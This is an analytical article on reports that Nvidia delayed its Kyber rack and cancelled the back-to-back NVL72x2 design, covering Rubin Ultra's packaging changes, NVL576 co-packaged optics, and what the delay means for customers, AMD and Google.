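SemiAnalysis's record on Kyber is mixed, and it has been less reliable when predicting Nvidia's next steps than when describing hardware. In 2025 it thought a 288-package Kyber was possible, but that version did not appear in 2026. It also expected a more powerful switch chip despite contrary evidence from suppliers, though it labelled this as its own belief. The July thread includes both reporting and prediction. It reports that NVL72x2 had already been cancelled, which SemiAnalysis could have learned from the customers involved. The 2028 date is at least partly a forecast, because it depends on how quickly factories can fix a problem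 that was still unsolved.

### What each company stood to gain

SemiAnalysis sells research, and a dramatic free thread posted before the markets opened is good advertising for it. 龙 reports that the thread ended by pointing to effects on makers of memory, circuit boards and servers, the sort of detail that paying clients want. The firm therefore has a reason to choose words like "massive", and perhaps to state a probable delay as certain.

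SemiAnalysis has less reason to invent a delay, because its clients would find out by 2028 at the latest. Many of them deal with Nvidia's suppliers and could find out much sooner. The Next Web notes that SemiAnalysis also expected Nvidia's data-centre revenue to beat Wall Street's forecasts, which would be an odd thing to tell the market if it were trying to lower the share price.

Nvidia had an interest in keeping customers committed. The Miami Herald explains that Nvidia's rapid product releases push cloud companies to keep spending and leave competitors little time to catch up. Some of those customers were designing buildings around Kyber's 800-volt supply, and an official delay would have given them a reason to reconsider. But a listed company can be sued for giving investors a false date. A short statement that is hard to disprove helps keep customers and limits the legal risk.

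The biggest cloud companies probably did not have to rely on that statement. They need to know years in advance what they will install, and if SemiAnalysis is right about NVL72x2, Nvidia had discussed the alternatives with them in some detail. The people who still had to guess in December 2026 were mostly investors, smaller customers and competitors.

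## What was the NVL72x2 stopgap, and why did customers object?

NVL72x2 was the only product in the July thread that cloud companies had apparently already seen and rejected. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia planned to stand two Oberon racks back to back and join them with copper NVLink. The name implies 72 GPUs per rack, so the pair would have formed a single 144-GPU domain, as large as Kyber's, without Kyber's midplane.

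The plan was either short-lived or known to few people. Patel and colleagues left it out of their 24 March 2026 list of expected Rubin Ultra systems, and by 5 July SemiAnalysis had reported its cancellation. In the March article, they did promise paying subscribers a rack concept that Nvidia had not yet announced, which may have been this one.

The pair would have matched Kyber's number of GPUs but spread them over two cabinets, although Tom's Hardware wrote that it would have reached "Kyber-class density". The difference in floor space might have been small, since the Kyber that Nvidia showed in 2025 also needed a second cabinet for power and cooling.

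### Why the backs had to face each other

All of the Oberon rack's NVLink wiring is at the back. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Dives Into Technical Details of Its Blackwell GB200 & GB300* describes NVLink connectors on the rear of each compute tray, alongside the coolant connectors. The shortest cable between two such racks therefore runs straight from the back of one to the back of the other.

A few tens of centimetres matter because the cables inside an Oberon rack already average about 62 centimetres, and Nvidia's two-way signalling has a reach of at least one metre. If the racks stood side by side, a cable between them would also have to cross the width of a rack, about 60 centimetres, bringing the average to more than 1.2 metres and the longest runs well beyond that. Placing the racks back to back might add only 10 or 20 centimetres.

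Amplifiers in the cables could extend their reach, and Nvidia used them in an earlier two-rack system. But an ordinary amplifier boosts a signal in only one direction, while each Rubin wire pair carries signals in both. Nvidia would have had to develop a more complicated amplifier or go back to using a separate pair for each direction, which would double the number of pairs between the racks.

### What it would have taken to join them

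The posts that 龙 quotes don't explain how Nvidia would have connected the switches. A Rubin Oberon rack has no free NVLink ports, because its 72 GPUs use all 5,184 of the 200-gigabit ports on its 36 switch chips. Nvidia could have dealt with this in two ways, assuming Rubin Ultra kept the same NVLink speed and switch capacity.

Nvidia could have rewired the racks like Kyber. In an ordinary Oberon rack, each GPU has two pairs to every switch chip. Nvidia could have left one of those pairs in place and run the other to a matching chip in the second rack. Each GPU would then have had one pair to each of the 72 chips, and any GPU could have reached any other through a single chip. The two racks would have needed no extra switches and would still have had 10,368 pairs in total, but half of those, 5,184, would have crossed from one rack to the other. The crossing would probably also have needed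 an extra connector so that a factory could ship the racks separately, and that connector would have added more loss and reflections.

Nvidia could instead have left the GPUs connected to their own rack's switches and added cables between the switches. For all the GPUs in one rack to send data to the other rack at full speed, the switches would have needed as many ports facing the other rack as facing the GPUs. That would have doubled the switch chips in each rack from 36 to 72, adding nine switch trays to a rack that already holds 27 trays and its power shelves.

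The first method seems more likely. It needs half as many chips, and it explains the odd position of the racks, since cables between switches could have left from the front.

### What customers reportedly said

SemiAnalysis attributed the cancellation to strong opposition from cloud providers and hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres. The Next Web quotes the reason as the "odd design and heavy operational burden". No published report names a customer that objected.

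Other reports describe the objection more loosely. Tom's Hardware wrote that customers balked at running two linked cabinets as a single unit. ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026) says they found the design inconvenient and too expensive to operate. Both are reasonable readings of "operational burden", but neither article cites a customer or a cost estimate.

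### What the burden probably consisted of

SemiAnalysis did not itemise the burden, so the details have to be inferred from how these racks work.

Repairs at the rear would have been the most obvious problem. Technicians normally pull trays out from the front, and *Case Study*, an Nvidia presentation on the Blackwell racks (Norton, 2025), lists blind-mate rear cables, which connect by themselves when a tray slides in. Changing a tray would therefore have been no harder than before. But the cable cartridges, coolant pipes and busbar are behind the trays, and a second rack pressed against the back of the first would have blocked access to them. A technician might have had to drain and disconnect a rack weighing about 1,800 kilograms, unplug thousands of NVLink pairs and roll the rack away.

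Blackwell's cable problems had given customers reason to worry about this. *Nvidia's Christmas Present* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2024) lists backplane issues among the causes of Blackwell's delays. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) says Nvidia has since put a lot of work into fixing them, so a Rubin rack should need fewer such repairs. A gap wide enough for a person would have solved the access problem, but it would have added the 60 centimetres of cable that the back-to-back position was meant to save.

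**The layout of the hall** would have had to change too. Operators usually arrange racks in rows, with an aisle in front for cool air and another behind for warm air. Rubin racks have no fans, so losing the warm aisle would matter little for cooling, but staff, pipes and power cables also reach the racks through it. Some customers also put cooling equipment on the back of the rack. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists rear-door heat exchangers as an option, and these take up the space where the second rack would have stood.

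Each rack would still have needed its own power and coolant. At the Rubin rack's maximum of 220 kilowatts, a pair would have drawn 440 kilowatts and needed about 10 litres of water a second if the water warmed by 10°C. Two separate Oberon racks would need just as much, and the pair would not have required Kyber's 800-volt supply. The difficulty would have been delivering that power and water to a block two racks deep in a hall designed for single rows.

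Removing an aisle also concentrates the weight. If a rack is 60 centimetres wide and 1.2 metres deep, and every aisle is 1.2 metres wide, ordinary rows put an average of 1,250 kilograms on each square metre of floor. Removing the rear aisles raises that by a third, to about 1,670. An operator could avoid the increase by widening the front aisles, but that would use up the floor space it had just saved.

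**Shared faults** would have been harder to avoid. According to *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)* (Arnold and Bowman, 2025), Meta's equipment reports a small coolant leak and lets the tray run until someone swaps it, but cuts the rack's power and coolant if the leak is at rack level. If Nvidia had wired NVL72x2 like Kyber, shutting down one rack would also have removed half the switches the other rack depended on. The other rack's 72 GPUs could have kept working, but with half their NVLink bandwidth.

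Even without that effect, a failure in either rack affects a customer that needs all 144 GPUs at once. If each rack were available 98% of the time and they failed independently, both would be available about 96% of the time.

Software would have needed changes as well. Oracle's *How OCI bet big on modern AI cloud* explains that the company's engineers had to automate GPU management across a whole rack for the first 72-GPU systems, and wrote new programming interfaces to do it. An operator would have had to extend tools like these to a two-rack machine and decide, for example, whether to take both racks out of service when one needed repair.

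Kyber would also have required new software, as well as new power equipment, yet some cloud companies were preparing for it. They may have been more willing to do that work because they expected to use Kyber for several years, including with Feynman, whereas NVL72x2 was a stopgap that Kyber might replace about a year later.

### Customers had accepted two racks before

Nvidia had already designed a system that spread one NVLink domain over two racks. GB200 NVL36x2, from the Blackwell generation, put 36 GPUs in each of two side-by-side racks. Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024), in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, expected most GB200 buyers to choose it over the single-rack NVL72.

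The main reason was power. A single NVL72 rack needed about 120 kilowatts, compared with about 40 typically for the previous generation's air-cooled GPU racks. Many data centres could not supply or cool 120 kilowatts in one place, but NVL36x2 needed only 66 per rack. According to the same article, Amazon also wanted to use its own network cards, and only the taller trays of the 36-GPU rack had enough air cooling for them.

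NVL36x2 used the second wiring method, with extra switches. Half of each switch chip's capacity served the GPUs in its own rack, and the other half served cables running from the front to the neighbouring rack. The system had 36 switch chips, twice as many as NVL72, and 162 thick copper cables with built-in amplifiers. Each cable carried 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. Together they carried 259 terabits per second each way, as much as 36 Blackwell GPUs could send at 7.2 terabits per second each, so the link between the racks was not a bottleneck.

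But Patel and colleagues calculated that the extra switches and cables used about 10 kilowatts, and that the copper for NVLink cost more than twice as much as in NVL72. Data going to the other rack also had to pass through two switch chips instead of one, though they thought the delay would be unnoticeable in training and would matter in inference only at unusually high speeds.

In early October 2024, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Nvidia had stopped developing NVL36x2. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels development of dual rack 72 GPU GB200* gives his explanation that managing three versions at once, two of them with 72 GPUs, had become too difficult. TweakTown's *NVIDIA 'halting developing' of GB200 NVL36x2 AI servers* adds that the single 36-GPU rack would go ahead as planned. Zhitong Finance's *NVIDIA suspends development of the dual-chassis version GB200 (NVL36×2) AI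 server* (2024) cites customer preference as another factor and indicates that Kuo made an exception for customers with custom requirements.

Meta built such a system, called Catalina, which joins 72 Blackwell GPUs in two racks with NVLink cables and has nine switch trays in each rack, as NVL36x2 did. Arnold and Bowman show one CPU for every GPU, twice Nvidia's usual ratio, which doubles the memory attached to the CPUs to 34.6 terabytes. Meta raised the power available to each rack to 93.5 kilowatts, and for older data halls it added racks that cool the liquid with air. ServerNews also notes that Nvidia's partners eventually built the two-rack configuration even though Nvidia had dropped it.

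At least one hyperscaler, Meta, was willing to operate two racks as one NVLink system. Catalina's layout also let Meta use buildings that could not have taken a full NVL72 rack. NVL72x2 would not have helped with that, because both of its racks would have been full. Its benefit was a larger NVLink domain, and customers would have had to decide whether that was worth giving up access to the back of the racks. In NVL36x2, by contrast, the cables between racks were at the front, and each GPU kept its full NVLink speed within its own rack if the other rack failed.

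### NVL288 and the limit of 144 ports

Nvidia's suppliers had also explored a larger pair, NVL288, which would have put two Kyber racks side by side with a copper backplane between them, for a domain of 288 GPUs. Patel and colleagues described it in March 2026 as a supply-chain concept that Nvidia had not officially discussed at its conference.

| | GB200 NVL36x2 | NVL72x2 | NVL288 |
|---|---|---|---|
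| Racks | two 36-GPU racks, side by side | two Oberon racks, back to back | two Kyber racks, side by side |
| GPUs in the domain | 72 | 144 | 288 |
| Switch chips between GPUs in different racks | 2 | probably 1 | 1 only with a larger switch chip |
| Needs Kyber's midplane | no | no | yes |
| What happened | Nvidia reportedly dropped it in 2024, but Meta built a version | Nvidia reportedly cancelled it by July 2026 | Nvidia had not announced it by March 2026 |

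The switch chip was the obstacle to a larger domain. For any GPU to reach any other through a single chip, each chip needs at least one port per GPU. Nvidia's chip has 144 ports, so it can connect at most 144 GPUs this way, whether they are in one Kyber rack or two Oberon racks. A domain of 288 GPUs would need the chip with twice as many ports that Patel and colleagues expected.

Without one, Nvidia would have to send data between the racks through two switch chips and free some ports for those links. If it fitted 108 switch chips in each rack instead of 72, and each used 96 ports for GPUs and 48 for the other rack, the links between racks could carry half of what the GPUs can send, which network engineers call oversubscription. This would slow traffic little when GPUs spread it evenly, because only about half would be going to the other rack. But if all the GPUs in one rack needed to send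 to the other at the same time, they could do so only at half speed. Patel and colleagues also mention a dragonfly network, which connects groups of switches with relatively few long cables.

NVL288 could not have replaced Kyber, even with the 20,736 extra copper pairs that a full connection could require. Each NVL288 system would have contained two Kyber racks, and therefore four of the midplanes that Nvidia was struggling to make.

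## What was left for Rubin Ultra in 2027?

If SemiAnalysis was right about Kyber and NVL72x2, Nvidia had two ways left to sell Rubin Ultra in 2027. It could put the GPU in the same 72-GPU Oberon rack as Rubin, or join eight of those racks with optical links, as it had announced for NVL576. The GPU had also reportedly shrunk, so even a Kyber rack delivered on time would have fallen well short of the one Huang announced in 2025.

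### From four dies to two

Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra as a package of four compute dies with 16 stacks of memory. In March 2025, Data Center Dynamics reported that Nvidia promised 100 petaflops and one terabyte of memory per package. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, and the figure is for FP4, a format that uses four bits for each number. A year later, Nvidia was still presenting the same package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*.

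About two weeks after that presentation, on 1 April 2026, TrendForce News' *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* relayed a contrary report from Taiwan's Commercial Times that current production plans were for two dies. It treats the four-die package as a market rumour, although Huang had announced it himself. SemiAnalysis reported the cancellation of the four-die version at the end of June and blamed "manufacturing execution concerns". Its July thread repeated that only the two-die version remained, with about half the performance.

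Shilov called the information unofficial and asked Nvidia for comment. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the change. Still, the two-die claim has somewhat better support than the midplane claim, because a newspaper with sources in chip manufacturing reported it three months before SemiAnalysis did.

The reported reasons concern packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, assembles these packages using CoWoS-L. This method places the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin intermediate layer, in which small pieces of silicon carry the dense wiring between neighbours. Commercial Times estimated that a four-die package would be 7.5 to 8 times the reticle limit, the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once. That limit is about 858 square millimetres, so the package would be equal in area to a square with sides a little over eight centimetres long.

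Large packages curl as they cool, for the same reason that large circuit boards bow. For a given curvature, the height of the curl grows with the square of the length, so a package twice as long curls four times as high. Thousands of tiny solder joints underneath still have to make contact. Mujtaba's round-up of industry rumours, *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues*, lists warping and poor yield as the reasons for the change.

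A package with more parts is also more likely to fail during assembly. If each die or memory stack had a 99% chance of attaching correctly, and one failure ruined the package, a package with two dies and eight stacks would be assembled successfully 90% of the time. With four dies and 16 stacks, that would fall to 82%, and each failure would waste twice as much silicon and memory.

Wccftech reported that some analysts saw the change as moving the same hardware from the package to the circuit board. Nvidia would mount two packages with two dies each instead of one package with four. Mujtaba expected the company to still deliver the performance it had announced this way, and pointed out that the Kyber blade shown in March 2026 had room for four GPUs.

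A blade with four two-die packages would have eight compute dies, the same as the 2025 blade, which had two four-die packages by SemiAnalysis's count. But Nvidia had since halved the number of blades in the rack from 72 to 36, so the 2026 rack would have 288 compute dies instead of 576. To make up the difference, Nvidia would have to fit 288 two-die packages into the rack, each with its own NVLink connections, and the midplanes would need twice as many signal pairs.

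### A quarter of the compute in one domain

At 100 petaflops each, 144 four-die packages provide 14.4 exaflops, which Nvidia rounded up to 15 when it announced the rack. An Oberon rack with 72 two-die packages at 50 petaflops each provides 3.6 exaflops, a quarter as much, because it has half as many packages and each provides half the compute.

| One scale-up domain | GPU packages | Compute dies | FP4 compute | GPU memory |
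|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber with four-die Rubin Ultra, as announced | 144 | 576 | 14.4 exaflops | about 147 TB |
| Kyber with two-die Rubin Ultra | 144 | 288 | 7.2 exaflops | about 55 TB |
| Oberon with two-die Rubin Ultra | 72 | 144 | 3.6 exaflops | about 28 TB |
| Oberon with Rubin | 72 | 144 | 3.6 exaflops | about 21 TB |
| NVL576 with two-die Rubin Ultra | 576 | 1,152 | 28.8 exaflops | about 221 TB |

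The memory figures for the two-die version assume eight stacks of 48 gigabytes, which was the expected design before Nvidia began considering smaller ones.

Nvidia also rates the ordinary Rubin GPU at 50 petaflops, so by this measure a Rubin Ultra rack would be no faster than the Rubin rack already shipping in November 2026. The actual chip would probably be faster, because "about half" is a rough figure and Shilov expected Nvidia to tune the smaller design to justify the upgrade.

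The comparison is for a single domain. Nvidia's total output could stay the same, because the 576 dies that would have filled one Kyber rack can instead fill four Oberon racks, which together still provide 14.4 exaflops. TrendForce News reported that TSMC's planned wafer volume had not changed. A customer running many copies of a model that fits within 72 GPUs might hardly notice the difference. Customers would lose out if their models need more than 72 GPUs constantly exchanging data.

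### Rubin Ultra in an Oberon rack

According to 龙, SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to fill the gap by selling far more Oberon racks, in both Rubin and Rubin Ultra versions. Patel and colleagues had already listed a 72-GPU Oberon version of Rubin Ultra alongside Kyber in March 2026.

The smaller, two-die GPU would suit that rack better. At Kyber's announced power per GPU, 72 four-die packages would draw 300 kilowatts, more than the 270 kilowatts that Nvidia's largest 54-volt busbars can carry. A two-die package should need roughly as much power as Rubin, whose rack draws at most 220 kilowatts.

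Rubin Ultra's main advantage over Rubin would then be memory. Both GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies beside the processor. Rubin uses 12-layer stacks of HBM4. Rubin Ultra was to use HBM4E, a faster version with more capacity per layer.

TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027*, published on 4 August 2026, reports that Nvidia had not yet chosen the memory for Rubin Ultra and had widened its evaluation beyond 12-layer HBM4E to include three lesser options. One reason was that TrendForce expected a general memory shortage in 2027, which would limit how much production capacity suppliers could devote to HBM. It was also unclear when 12-layer HBM4E would pass its tests and how quickly its yield would improve.

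TrendForce gives the expected speeds per data line but not the totals per GPU. The totals in the table below are calculated for a package with eight stacks, assuming 2,048 data lines per stack, four gigabytes per layer of HBM4E and three per layer of HBM4.

| Memory in a two-die package | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4E, 12 layers | 384 GB | 29–33 TB/s |
| HBM4E, 8 layers | 256 GB | 29–33 TB/s |
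| HBM4, 12 layers | 288 GB | 23–25 TB/s |
| HBM4, 8 layers | 192 GB | 23–25 TB/s |
| Rubin, for comparison | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

With HBM4E, the two-die GPU compares better with the four-die version on memory bandwidth than on compute. Nvidia's 2025 announcement gave the Kyber rack 4.6 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or about 32 terabytes per second for each four-die package. Faster memory would let a package with half as many stacks come close to that. An Oberon rack would then have about half the announced Kyber rack's memory bandwidth but only a quarter of its compute. A GPU generating text often spends more time reading parameters and conversation data from memory than doing arithmetic, so memory bandwidth may be the better basis for comparing the racks on that work.

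But with 12-layer HBM4, Rubin Ultra would be almost the same product as Rubin. TrendForce thinks Nvidia is putting speed ahead of the number of GPUs it can ship in this generation, and expects it to make any cuts in the number of layers. Eight 12-layer stacks use 96 memory dies, while eight 8-layer stacks use 64. With 8-layer stacks, the same supply of dies would equip one and a half times as many GPUs, each with a third less memory.

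The report also gives reason to doubt the advertised terabyte of memory. TrendForce says that 12-layer HBM4E was Nvidia's baseline from 2025 through the first half of 2026, but 16 such stacks hold only 768 gigabytes. A terabyte would require 16-layer stacks, according to the capacities Mujtaba gives. If both are right, Nvidia was already planning to use less memory when it showed the one-terabyte part in March.

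### How NVL576 would join eight racks

NVL576 was the only announced Rubin Ultra system that could have more than 144 GPUs in one domain. Copper would still connect the 72 GPUs inside each of its eight Oberon racks, and optical links would carry NVLink traffic between the racks. Patel and colleagues thought co-packaged optics were by far the most likely way to do this, though Nvidia had not ruled out ordinary plug-in transceivers.

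In an ordinary network switch, an electrical signal leaves the chip and crosses much of the circuit board to a transceiver at the front. By then it is weak and distorted, so the transceiver uses a signal processor to clean it up before converting it to light. Co-packaged optics move the conversion into the switch chip's package. The signal travels a centimetre or two to a component called an optical engine, which generally doesn't need a signal processor. A laser, usually in a separate module that technicians can replace, supplies steady light through a fibre. A modulator in the engine varies the light's brightness to encode the data. A second fibre carries the light to another switch, where a detector converts it back into an electrical signal.

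Data staying within a rack would take the usual route over copper, through one switch chip. To reach a GPU in another rack, the data would go:

- over copper to a switch chip in its own rack
- through a fibre to a switch chip in a second layer, which joins the racks
- through another fibre to a switch chip in the destination rack
- over copper to the GPU

The second layer is necessary because a switch chip has only 144 ports and cannot connect directly to 576 GPUs. It is also expensive. Nvidia has not published the number of switches, but a full-speed version with the 144-port chip would need three times as many as eight separate racks:

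- Each rack has 72 GPUs × 72 NVLink pairs, or 5,184 connections, and needs as many again facing outward. That takes 72 switch chips instead of 36.
- The eight racks together have 41,472 outward connections, which takes another 288 chips in the second layer.
- The total is 8 × 72 + 288 = 864 switch chips, compared with 288 for eight ordinary racks.

Nvidia could use fewer by giving GPUs less bandwidth between racks than within them. The larger switch chip that SemiAnalysis hoped for would also halve the number.

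With ordinary transceivers, such a network would use a lot of power. At full speed, the links between the racks and the second layer would need 20,736 transceivers of 800 gigabits per second. At 16 or 17 watts each, they would use about 340 kilowatts, almost a fifth of what eight Rubin racks draw at their maximum. If co-packaged optics saved the same 70% here as SemiAnalysis estimates for scale-out networks, power use would fall to about 100 kilowatts.

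Patel and colleagues had seen the cost problem in an earlier concept for 576 Blackwell GPUs, where plug-in transceivers made the system too expensive to make economic sense. Nvidia has nevertheless built a Blackwell prototype of this size, named Polyphe, with plug-in optics. The arrangement of racks and switches is therefore better understood than the Kyber midplane was, and the main uncertainty is whether the optical parts can be made cheaply enough and in large enough numbers.

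### Why the optics are hard to produce

The core of a typical long-distance fibre is about nine micrometres wide, and the light path on the chip is narrower. Misaligning them by about a micrometre can lose a noticeable share of the light. If each 200-gigabit connection had its own fibre in each direction, a full-speed NVL576 would need about 83,000 fibres between its two layers of switches, each joined accurately at both ends. Sending several colours of light through one fibre would reduce the number but make the optical engines more complicated.

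Yield falls because each package holds so many engines. A switch chip in the second layer handles 28.8 terabits per second in each direction, which would take 18 engines of 1.6 terabits per second. If each engine had a 98% chance of working after assembly, about 70% of packages would have all 18 working. A manufacturer can test engines beforehand and discard bad ones, but attaching a good engine can still damage it or the costly switch chip beside it.

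Heat is another difficulty. Nvidia's first network switches with co-packaged optics use ring-shaped modulators, which are small and save power but respond to only a narrow band of wavelengths. That band shifts as the ring warms up, and the rings sit next to a switch chip whose temperature changes with its workload. Each ring therefore needs a small heater and a control circuit to stay matched to its laser.

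Repairs are harder as well. A technician can replace a plug-in transceiver in a minute or two without touching the switch, but a failed engine inside the package may require replacing the whole switch tray. This would matter more for NVLink than for the scale-out network. A Rubin GPU can send nine times as much data over NVLink, so an optical NVLink network at full speed would need far more engines for the same number of GPUs.

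### Test volumes, even before the July report

SemiAnalysis had low expectations for NVL576 well before reporting trouble. In March 2026, a week after Nvidia announced the system, Patel and colleagues described it as low-volume and for testing. They expected optical NVLink to reach real volume only with NVL1152, the eight-rack Kyber system planned for Feynman. On that view, NVL576 was partly a way for Nvidia and a few customers to learn to run optical NVLink on racks they already understood.

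The July thread therefore added little about NVL576 except the possibility that even the test systems would slip.

Patel and colleagues rejected rumours of optical NVLink inside Kyber, and listed copper as the only scale-up connection for Rubin Ultra in both of its single-rack versions. But Mujtaba later wrote that Rubin Ultra would be Nvidia's first chip to make heavy use of co-packaged optics.

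In the second half of 2026, co-packaged optics were further along in scale-out networks than in NVLink. Nvidia had announced InfiniBand and Ethernet switches that used them in March 2025, so its suppliers had some practice. For NVLink, SemiAnalysis was still describing unsolved production problems in July. It expected the volume to come with the Feynman generation, which was still due in 2028 when Kerravala wrote in November. Even if NVL576 reached a few customers in 2027, most buyers of Rubin Ultra would get 72 GPUs per domain.

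### Kyber and Feynman in 2028

SemiAnalysis's July post referred to the Kyber NVL144 that Nvidia had shown for Rubin Ultra, so read literally it puts the first Kyber racks in 2028 with Rubin Ultra inside. But Feynman was due in the same year, and Patel and colleagues listed three systems for it:

| Feynman system | Racks | Inside each rack | Between racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | one Oberon | copper | no NVLink |
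| NVL144 | one Kyber | copper | no NVLink |
| NVL1152 | eight Kyber | copper, in SemiAnalysis's view | co-packaged optics |

Two of the three need Kyber, so the midplane would remain a problem for Nvidia even if it never sold a Rubin Ultra version of the rack. An NVL1152 system would contain 16 midplanes. It might also need twice as many optical connections as NVL576, since it would have twice as many GPUs.

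Shipping Kyber with Rubin Ultra first would let Nvidia find the midplane's faults with a GPU it already understood. If the company waited for Feynman, it would have to introduce a new rack and a new GPU together, and NVL1152 would add optical NVLink. Feynman is also an ambitious chip. Patel and colleagues list its planned features as a new TSMC process called A16, dies bonded directly on top of one another and custom memory. But a few months of sales before Feynman would be a poor return on a difficult product.

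Work on the present midplane would probably carry over to Feynman. Nvidia has not managed to double the speed of each copper pair, so Feynman's pairs would probably run at about the same speed as Rubin's. A board good enough for Rubin Ultra could then serve Feynman, provided each GPU kept 72 pairs. If Nvidia wanted more NVLink bandwidth per GPU, it would need more pairs, and probably more layers in a board that factories already struggled to make.

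Nvidia has given conflicting accounts of how much copper Feynman would use. Its technical blog describes optical links from rack to rack in NVL1152, but Huang told financial analysts in March 2026 that the system would be "all CPO". If he meant that literally, optics would replace the copper inside the racks too, and NVL1152 would not need the current midplane. Patel and colleagues thought Nvidia would more likely keep copper inside the rack because of cost, reliability and the difficulty of making the optics, but they warned that the plan could easily change. The single-rack NVL144 would need the copper board in either case.

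## What would a delay change for customers, rivals and suppliers?

If SemiAnalysis is right, customers who wanted 144 GPUs in one domain will have to manage with 72 for about a year longer than they expected. How much the delay harms them depends mostly on how large their models are and how quickly they need answers.

### Which workloads would miss the bigger domain?

Nobody outside Nvidia can measure the difference directly until a 144-GPU rack ships. Published benchmarks usually compare systems that differ in chip and software as well as domain. For example, SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) includes a comparison of a 72-GPU Blackwell Ultra rack with the seventh generation of Google's AI chip, the TPU. Its heading is "Apples to Bananas", because the Nvidia system used separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers and the TPU system did not.

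AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, claims that a 72-GPU domain "significantly increases" inference throughput for models too big for an eight-GPU server, and that training benefits even more, but it gives no figures. Going from eight GPUs to 72 is a ninefold increase, so even a large gain from that step would be weak evidence about the effect of doubling from 72 to 144.

Suppose two mixture-of-experts models store each parameter in four bits and run on the two-die Rubin Ultra with 384 gigabytes of memory and 30 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Suppose also that the operator divides the parameters evenly over the domain and has enough conversations to keep every expert in use at every step.

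| | 1 trillion parameters | 10 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Memory the parameters need | 0.5 TB | 5 TB |
| Share of all memory in a 72-GPU domain | 2% | 18% |
| Share of all memory in a 144-GPU domain | 1% | 9% |
| Time to read the parameters once, 72 GPUs | 0.2 ms | 2.3 ms |
| Time to read the parameters once, 144 GPUs | 0.1 ms | 1.2 ms |

Both models fit into 72 GPUs, but an operator with 144 GPUs in two separate domains has to store two copies. For the larger model, that leaves about 45 terabytes for conversations instead of 50. Each GPU also holds twice as many experts, so reading them takes 1.2 milliseconds longer for every token. That is 6% of the time available per token at 50 tokens a second and 23% at 200. A delay would therefore most affect a company that serves a very large model at high speed, and would barely affect the same company if it served the smaller model.

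The operator could instead spread one copy over both domains, which moves some of the traffic to the slower scale-out network. In the earlier example of a model with 60 layers and 1,000 conversations per GPU, if the router now picks eight experts for each token, half of them will usually be in the other domain. Each GPU must then send 4.8 gigabytes over the scale-out network to add one token to each of its conversations. At Rubin's speeds that takes 24 milliseconds, more than the 20 available.

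Software can avoid most of this. It can send each token across once, copy it over NVLink to the four or so experts on the far side, add up their results there and send back the sum. This cuts the traffic to 1.2 gigabytes, which takes 6 milliseconds to transfer, and the GPUs can compute on another batch in the meantime. The latency of each crossing is harder to hide. If it were 5 microseconds, the 120 crossings would add 0.6 milliseconds per token, which is 3% of the time available at 50 tokens a second and 30% at 500.

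Other work is less sensitive. A company summarising documents overnight has nobody waiting for the next token, so it can use bigger batches. Training a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, mostly involves communication between neighbouring chips. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives this as the reason a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around and which links each chip only to its neighbours, works well for dense training. Google still uses a torus to connect 9,600 of its training chips. Training a mixture-of-experts model sends tokens in all directions, as inference does, but software has more freedom during training to overlap that traffic with computing.

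### Buildings that might be ready before the racks

A delay would be more awkward for customers who had already started building. A company that planned around what Huang said in 2025 could have a data hall ready in late 2027 but no Kyber racks to put in it.

A data hall planned for Kyber could open with Oberon racks instead. The two-megawatt power unit that Nvidia planned for each row would supply three Kyber racks at 600 kilowatts each or nine Oberon racks at 220 kilowatts each. The nine Oberon racks would hold 648 GPUs, compared with 432 in the three Kyber racks. They would need three times as many rack positions, each with coolant pipes and network cables, and a floor that could carry about 16 tonnes of racks. A hall laid out for a few very dense racks may not have that space, in which case some of its power would go unused.

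Voltage is another obstacle, because a hall wired only for 800 volts would need equipment to step the supply down to Oberon's 54 volts, unless Nvidia sold a version of Oberon that accepted 800. Operators who kept an ordinary alternating-current supply alongside the 800-volt one would have less difficulty.

Kyber racks would still need the new voltage with the smaller Rubin Ultra. If a two-die package uses about as much power as a Rubin, a Kyber rack would draw around 440 kilowatts. At 54 volts that is more than 8,000 amps, still too much for Nvidia's largest busbars. But each two-megawatt unit could then supply four Kyber racks instead of three, so the building would have spare power.

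Customers can still use their 800-volt equipment when Kyber arrives, with either Rubin Ultra or Feynman, so a delay mainly means that the money they spent on it earns nothing until then. The loss may be smaller if the power equipment is late too, as SemiAnalysis reportedly forecast. Customers who haven't ordered it yet are in the best position, because they can keep buying Oberon and decide later.

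### Could AMD and Google overtake Rubin Ultra?

SemiAnalysis suggested that a delay would give rivals an opening in domain size. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* names two rival systems, AMD's MI500X and Google's "TPUv8i Broadfly". The correct spelling is Boardfly, Google's name for the network that joins its TPU 8i chips.

AMD's current rack, Helios, links 72 MI455X GPUs in one domain, the same number as Oberon. AMD launched it on 23 July (AMD, 2026), and OpenAI expected to bring its first Helios racks online in the fourth quarter. AMD lists a total bandwidth of 260 terabytes per second between the GPUs, or 3.6 per GPU, the same as NVLink on Rubin.

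For its next generation, AMD has announced MI500 GPUs for 2027 and a rack called Helios 500, but it has not given a domain size or link speed. *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Burke, 2026) reports that AMD executives promised a larger domain, with both copper and optical links. The only number comes from a leak. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD preps Mega Pod with 256 Instinct MI500 AI GPUs, Verano CPUs*, SemiAnalysis in 2025 described a system with 256 GPUs in three linked racks, due in late 2027. Two of the racks would hold 128 GPUs each, and the one between them would hold 18 trays of switches. The article warns that these were early plans.

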